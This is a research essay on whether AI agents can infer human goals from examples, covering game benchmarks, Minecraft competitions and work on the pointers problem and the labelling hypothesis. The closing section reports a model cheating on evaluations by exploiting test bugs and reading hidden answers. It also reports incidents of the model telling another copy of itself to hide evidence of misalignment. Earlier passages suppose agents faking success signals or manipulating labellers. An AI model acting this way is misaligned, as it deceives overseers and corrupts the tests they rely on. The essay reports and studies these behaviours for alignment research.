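The model learns these similarities from the agents' choices, so they describe how the network groups objects, which may differ from how people would group them. We can apply this formula to an agent that trains on a red cross, using the published numbers. The target is 1.43 and the red cross starts at −1.38, so its value rises by about 2.82. The similarity of a red cross to itself is 12.6.

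| Object | Similarity to red cross | Value before | Value after | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | 7.9 | −1.19 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Red ring | 3.1 | −2.03 | −1.34 | 9% |
| Neither | – | 0 | 0 | 33% |

We get the last column by raising e to the power of each value after training, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. The model therefore predicts that the agent will usually go for the other cross and seldom choose the other red object.

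The formula also explains why an early goal can interfere with a later one. Brown and Young found that when two successive goals shared a feature, the agent valued the later goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, if an agent already values red things, a new red goal starts closer to its target value, so the value of its new shape rises less.

The model, fitted to agents trained in one stage, predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than any alternative the researchers tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter only a little overall. The researchers used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent, so the preference for shape may not hold for other systems.

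These agents also trained on a reward, so the study doesn't test inference from pointers. But it does suggest that an agent given several sets of good screens in turn might keep pursuing features of the early screens after later ones had shown that those features didn't matter. An experimenter could check for this by presenting the same screens in a different order.

### Changing the setting after a demonstration

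Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, test whether an agent can do what a demonstrator wanted in a new setting. A robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace with coloured blocks and coloured goal regions. In one task, it has to push every block that matches a region's colour into that region. In others, it has to line the blocks up or group them by shape.

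All the demonstrations for a task start from the same arrangement. The researchers choose arrangements that rule out obvious misreadings, so that a person could work out the goal from a few demonstrations. They then change one aspect of the setting at a time, such as the blocks' colours, shapes, positions or number, and grade the agent from 0 to 1 on the original task. Every attempt lasts a fixed time, because ending it early would show the agent that it had succeeded.

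This design makes it easier to see what the agent learned. If the task is to push a block into a corner, an agent that fails when the block's colour changes relies on an irrelevant detail. If the task is to group blocks by colour, the agent should behave differently when the colours change, and one that repeats its old movements has ignored something essential.

The table shows average scores over all the tasks for behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's moves, and GAIL, the adversarial method mentioned earlier. Both methods learned from ten demonstrations per task.

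| Setting | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Everything shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Both methods depended heavily on where objects were. In a task that required removing the one block whose colour didn't match its region, the agent drove along much the same arc wherever it started. New colours caused more trouble than new shapes, and some agents froze when they saw an unfamiliar colour. The maze agents were more sensitive to shape, so an experimenter can't assume that every network will rely on the same kind of feature.

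Training the agents on several tasks at once gave mixed results. It might have taught them which details tend to matter, but it often made no difference or made them worse. Changing the agents' viewpoint helped more. When the robot had to drive into a region, agents whose view moved with the robot learned to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which also worked for regions in new places. Agents with a fixed view from above often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner.

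Most of these failures look like brittle skills, since an agent that freezes or repeats an arc isn't competently pursuing a different goal. MAGICAL's scores alone don't distinguish brittle skills from a wrong goal. If the usual control agent, trained on the true score, succeeds in a new setting, the experimenter can retrain the original agent there on its inferred reward. If it still does badly, it has probably inferred the wrong goal.

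The same procedure would work with examples of good states. The experimenter could take example screens from ordinary Breakout, let the agent infer a reward from them, and then retrain it on that reward in several HackAtari versions of the game. Recolouring the bricks would test whether the inferred reward depends on their colour, which is irrelevant to the goal.

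## What can a game score not tell us about learning human values?

Suppose an agent learns from example screens that the bricks in Breakout should be cleared, and it still clears them after the experimenter changes their colour. It has learned what Breakout players want, but several researchers doubt that this would be much evidence that it could learn what people want outside games.

### Guessing from a short list

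An agent may score well in an Atari game without being taught the goal, because the game's design may reveal it. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out that in many of the games, an agent that doesn't do what winning requires will die or get stuck. They cite experiments in which agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward from the game, still tended to score well. In his newsletter, Shah, the competition's lead organiser, gives the example of Pong, in which the player either hits the ball back or dies.

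The clearest example from Kostrikov and colleagues is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward. They gave an agent a reward of log 2, about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did. Falling over ends the attempt, so the agent could collect more only by staying upright. It earned a true reward of 1,000, about a third of an expert's. An agent in Hopper can therefore get an inference ratio of roughly a third with no evidence about the goal.

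Shah and his co-organisers responded with BASALT, a competition set in Minecraft, an open-ended building game in which people pursue all sorts of goals. Entrants trained agents for four tasks:

- Find a cave.
- Make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- Build an animal pen in a village and lead a pair of animals into it.
- Build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

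BASALT's organisers supplied a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward. Human judges watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the better one, and a chess-style rating system turned their choices into scores. Since the agents' developers had a written description of the goal, BASALT tests how well a system can carry out a loosely worded request, not whether it can infer a goal from pointers.

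Human judges wouldn't give a third of the marks to a robot that stands still, but they can't tell whether an agent inferred the goal or its developers wrote the goal into its code. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the first-place team, KAIROS, labelled about 82,000 images by hand to train a network to recognise caves, animals and water. The team then used its own understanding of the goal to write rules for what to do next, and the agent mostly followed them. In the cave task, for instance, the agent ended its attempt once the network recognised a cave with high confidence.

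NotYourRL, the team in third place, came closer to value learning. They used the method of Ibarz and colleagues but had no time to collect human comparisons, so a program ranked people's clips above the agent's and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model trained on these rankings picked the higher-ranked clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks. Training the agent on this model made no visible difference to its behaviour, and the team left the model out of their entry. The reward model may have learned to recognise human play without learning what makes a good waterfall.

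*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar outcome for the 2022 competition. The table gives average scores over the four tasks. The scores are relative, so only the differences between them matter.

| Entrant | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | Hand-written scripts combined with trained networks | 0.73 |
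| UniTeam (second) | Copying a person's moves from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitating the recordings | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from human comparisons | −0.36 |
| Random play | – | −1.35 |

KAIROS, which had switched to learning a reward from people's choices, did no better than plain imitation. These systems were far weaker than today's, so the gap to human players is out of date, but it is still a problem to credit the agent with its developers' understanding. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that an entrant can place high on a leaderboard without doing what a competition was meant to encourage, and they gave separate prizes for interesting research.

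Human judgement is also a coarser measure than a score. Judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021 and between 27% and 44% in 2022, although the organisers recruited them differently each year.

### Changing the goal

An experimenter can change a game's goal to make it harder to guess while still keeping an exact score. A reader of Shah's newsletter suggested a version of Pong in which the player tries to lose, and a version of Breakout in which only certain bricks should break. Shah agreed that the standard games would be easy to improve on, but he expected the results to remain unrealistic in ways that matter.

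Testing an agent on opposite goals can help show whether it learns from the examples. Suppose the experimenter runs the Pong test twice, once with examples from players who want to win and once from players who want to lose. A game ends when one side has 21 points. An agent that ignores the examples and wins every game 21–0 gets a grade of 21 in the first test and −21 in the second, for an average of zero. An agent that learns from the examples can get 21 in both. However, losing at Pong takes no skill, since a paddle that never moves will lose. The Breakout version is better in this respect because the agent has to aim.

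The software that altered Pong and Kangaroo in the previous section can also change a game's goal. An experimenter can replace the reward at every step (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024, *HackAtari*). In Kangaroo, for example, the new reward can be smaller for punching monkeys and larger for reaching the child. By 2025, according to Delfosse and colleagues, the software offered variations of more than 33 games. People can also convey an unusual goal to an agent, as Christiano and colleagues showed when they trained agents in new behaviours with about an hour of human comparisons.

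A game can score an agent exactly even when it has an enormous number of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft game in which a person has a particular house in mind and an assistant helps to build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player adds 1 point to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 1. The design is close to the harder, two-player test that P. proposed.

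A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 building actions. Adding an assistant trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, did not help, as the pair completed 71.6% with 203 actions. An agent trained with PPO easily built houses when given the plan, so the difficulty came from not having the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

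The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates what to aim for from how to achieve it. A network predicts the person's next actions and the reward for each possible move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. With this assistant, the pair completed 79.8% of the house and the person needed only 158 actions. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed, and it could learn from a correction. In one case, it built the walls too tall, and after the person broke one extra block, it removed the rest.

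This is good evidence that a system can infer one goal among very many. But the assistant had trained on other houses with the true reward, so it had already learned what houses tend to look like before inferring a new one. A person's wishes may not belong to any family of goals for which someone knows the true reward.

### Caring about what nobody sees

The person in the building game can see the whole house and check each block, but people also care about things they will never check. John Wentworth describes the difficulty this creates in *The Pointers Problem*, and Demski later wrote a follow-up under the same title.

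Suppose an AI shows somebody pictures from two possible worlds and asks which world is better. In one world, a genocide is under way in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it. The person ranks the worlds equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. If a few pictures do show mass graves, those pictures probably come from news reports, and the AI may conclude that people want atrocities kept out of the news.

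Wentworth's explanation is that people's values depend on latent variables, which are the parts of their picture of the world that they infer instead of observing. Somebody who wants a friend to be happy cares about the friend's happiness, not about the smile that suggests it. But their choices depend only on their estimate of it. If X stands for the things they care about and u(X) for how good they are, the person chooses whatever gives the highest

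E[u(X) | what they have seen]

An AI that observes a person's choices learns about this estimate. It can't directly tell what the person would have chosen if they had known X.

An invented version of Seaquest shows how this could go wrong. A diver is trapped where the player can't see him, and a lamp on the screen lights up to indicate that he is alive. He is equally likely to be alive or dead, and the lamp is right 90% of the time. If the player values a living diver at 1 and a dead one at 0, a screen with the lamp lit has an expected value of 0.9 and one with the lamp dark 0.1, so the player will always choose lit screens as examples of good states. If the agent can either bring the diver air or jam the lamp on, jamming the lamp will reproduce everything the examples have in common but let the diver die.

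An experimenter could build this. According to the HackAtari paper, the console's memory stores an object's visibility as well as its position, so a game can keep track of a diver that it doesn't draw. Somebody who sees only the screen would choose the examples, and the experimenter would grade the agent on the diver's condition in memory. The agent would also need some evidence that distinguishes the diver from the lamp, because without it no reasoner could pass. For example, recordings might show players swimming down to check on the diver when they know that the lamp is broken.

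Better displays help in particular cases. When the robot hand only seemed to grasp an object, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This improved people's estimates, but the robot still learned from those estimates.

Wentworth also considers having the AI describe its possible actions and letting people rank them. To rank them well, people would need to foresee the consequences and have an accurate picture of the world. They would also need the concepts to understand each action, which nobody had for genetic engineering before modern science. Watching what people do can miss some of their values, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

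A game score can't tell us what an AI should do for someone who values something that corresponds to nothing in the world, such as the happiness of ghosts. The diver is a set of numbers in memory, so there is a definite answer to whether he is alive, and the experimenter knows where to look. Wentworth thinks that many concepts outside games also correspond to something. For instance, "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien could find it. But he has no general method for deciding which concepts are like trees and which are like ghosts, whereas in a game the experimenter decides this by writing the reward.

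### When the labels are part of the world

The people who choose examples are also part of the world, which causes the problem in Demski's bridge-building example from the first section. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski uses that example to compare three designs.

The simplest design trains a classifier on what the camera sees, so a video of a bridge can fool it. The developers can add examples of a television in front of the camera, labelled as failures, but they would have to think of every such trick in advance. This gets harder if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

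In another design, the classifier judges situations in the system's model of the physical world, so it should reject even a new trick with a television. If the system later revises its model of physics, it can retrain the classifier on the same examples. But the model may also contain the people who labelled the examples, so the classifier could learn that the goal is whatever those people labelled as bridge-building (the labelling hypothesis).

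The labelling hypothesis fits perfect labels as well as the intended goal does, and any mistakes in the labels make it fit better. Suppose people label 100 situations and get two wrong. If the goal is real bridges and people err 2% of the time, the probability of exactly these labels is

0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02² ≈ 1/18,000

The labelling hypothesis predicts every label, including the mistakes, so the labels have a probability of 1 under it. If both hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand, the labels favour this wrong hypothesis by 18,000 to 1.

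The labelling hypothesis could be treated as less plausible from the start, because it has to describe the people and their records as well as the bridges, but this only delays the problem when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose it starts out 10¹⁵ times less plausible than the intended goal. Every 100 labels with the same share of mistakes favour it by another factor of 18,000, so it overtakes the intended goal after about 350 labels. Perfect labels favour neither hypothesis. Extra examples of failure can't help, because to tell the two apart, people would have to label the same situation as both a success and a failure.

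Demski's hypothesis is about the specific situations in the training record. A comment under the post describes a broader version, in which the system pursues whatever would lead people to add something to the examples. Such a system might manipulate people to get its labels.

Demski's remaining design has people evaluate the hypotheses themselves, for example by classifying made-up cases. One could be an imaginary world that contains a bridge but nobody to label it. People would say it contains a bridge, while the labelling hypothesis implies it doesn't. Demski is unsure exactly how this should work. The system would also have to explain what it had learned in terms people understand, which is itself a large problem.

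An ordinary Atari game can't be used to tell whether an agent has made this mistake. The experimenter labels the Breakout screens outside the game, so nothing the agent does with the joystick can change a label. An agent whose goal is to clear the bricks will therefore play the same way, and get the same score, as an agent whose goal is to reach states the experimenter would label as good.

The experimenter could put a labeller into the game. For example, a small figure beside the wall could raise a flag when the last brick breaks, so that every good screen shows a raised flag. A spare button would let the agent raise the flag itself, but the true reward would count only bricks. Edited screens with an empty wall and no figure would serve as Demski's imaginary world. This would test whether an agent confuses the goal with a signal of approval inside the game. An agent that passed might still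 confuse the goal with the real experimenter's approval, if it were capable enough to know that the experimenter exists.

### A person inside the game

If the game contains a simulated person, the experimenter can also test whether an agent learns that person's preferences without being told to. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested this in a grid world. The agent earned reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it took too many, a simulated person became angry and started taking them back. The agent could switch on an electric fence to scare the person away, but the fence reduced its reward at every step. The best policy was to switch the fence on just before the person became angry, so the agent had to track the person's mood.

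Wichers then trained small predictors of whether the person was content, using 50 labelled examples. Some predictors received the activity inside the agent's neural network, and others the image of the grid. The table gives each predictor's AUC, the chance that it rates a random contented moment above a random discontented one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the predictor received | Agent lost reward when the person took apples | Agent lost nothing |
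|---|---|---|
| The agent's internal activity | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The image | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The agent used what it had learned about the person to drive them off. Its internal activity was more informative than the image only when the person's anger was bad for the agent, which suggests that the agent learned about the person because it needed to, and not just because any trained network extracts useful features.

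In *Extraction of human preferences*, Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021) tried to extend this to VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire. A monster stood in for the human, and its "preference" was whether it attacked the agent or an infected marine. The team tried adding new layers to the agent's network, compressing the network's internal activity, and searching for a part of the network that already carried the information. With 50 labelled examples, none of these did better than a network trained directly on the screen, and the team stopped the project.

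The agent may have learned something about the monster despite the negative result. If the screen makes it obvious whom the monster is attacking, data on the agent's internal activity can do little to improve a prediction. A commenter suggested that the method can help only when a preference is hard to read from the screen but the agent can still learn it. Mislav Jurić, a member of the team, agreed and said they had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition. The team had also started work on the strategy game StarCraft II, where training was expensive and unstable.

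Being angry about apples and attacking a marine are much simpler than real human preferences. In both studies, the programmers wrote the preference as a simple rule, much as a game designer writes a score. The studies are more useful for measuring what an agent knows about a person separately from what it does for them. In the grid world, what the agent did for the person did not match what it knew about them at all.

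### Is inference the bottleneck?

If Beth Barnes is right that learning human values won't be the obstacle for advanced AI, a test of whether a system can infer a goal measures an ability that will stop mattering as AI advances.

P. replied that a system's model of the world might contain a great deal of information about human values, as it does about everything else. To use that information as an objective, somebody would have to isolate it well enough for a system to optimise it and get better-than-human results. P. didn't expect this to happen by default. P. thought that no working algorithm did it, and that the known theoretical ones would fail even with unlimited computing power.

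The two positions are compatible, because Barnes's claim is about what a system will know and P.'s is about whether anyone can use that knowledge as a goal. A language model that accurately answers questions about people's wishes partly isolates those wishes. But the frozen reward models on Atari also predicted preferences well until an agent started to optimise them. A language model that answers accurately about familiar situations may fail in the same way.

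P. also preferred games to text because a game's score shows what the agent's actions achieved. In a text task, a system can give a plausible but false account of what its actions would achieve without anyone noticing. The advantage of games depends on the agent earning its score in the intended way.

Recent evidence shows how badly this can fail. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR is an evaluation organisation that grew out of the project Barnes ran at ARC. On its standard harness, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task disallows as cheating. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

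METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

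METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The most likely explanation for some of the cheating is that the model understood the task and did something else. When a task rules out a strategy and a model this capable uses it anyway, a misunderstanding seems improbable. Exploiting a bug is more ambiguous, because the model may have interpreted the goal as passing the tests by any means. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, which fits the idea that some cases depend on how the model interprets the request.

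Concealment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A system that thought its conduct was acceptable would have little reason to hide it. METR doesn't say how common this was. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and disclosed the behaviour.

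This evidence supports Barnes's view that a system can fail people for reasons other than misunderstanding them. It doesn't show that inference is solved, because the software tasks came with written instructions, and following an instruction is easier than working out what somebody wants from fifty game screens.

An experimenter could use a game to distinguish the two failures. The experimenter would leave in a glitch that fills the score display with nines, give the agent its examples, ask it what the player wants and whether the player would accept the glitch, and then let it play. An agent that says the player wants the bricks gone and would not accept the glitch, but uses the glitch anyway, has inferred the goal and ignored it. The experimenter would have to grade agents by counting broken bricks, because that agent would rank first on the displayed score.
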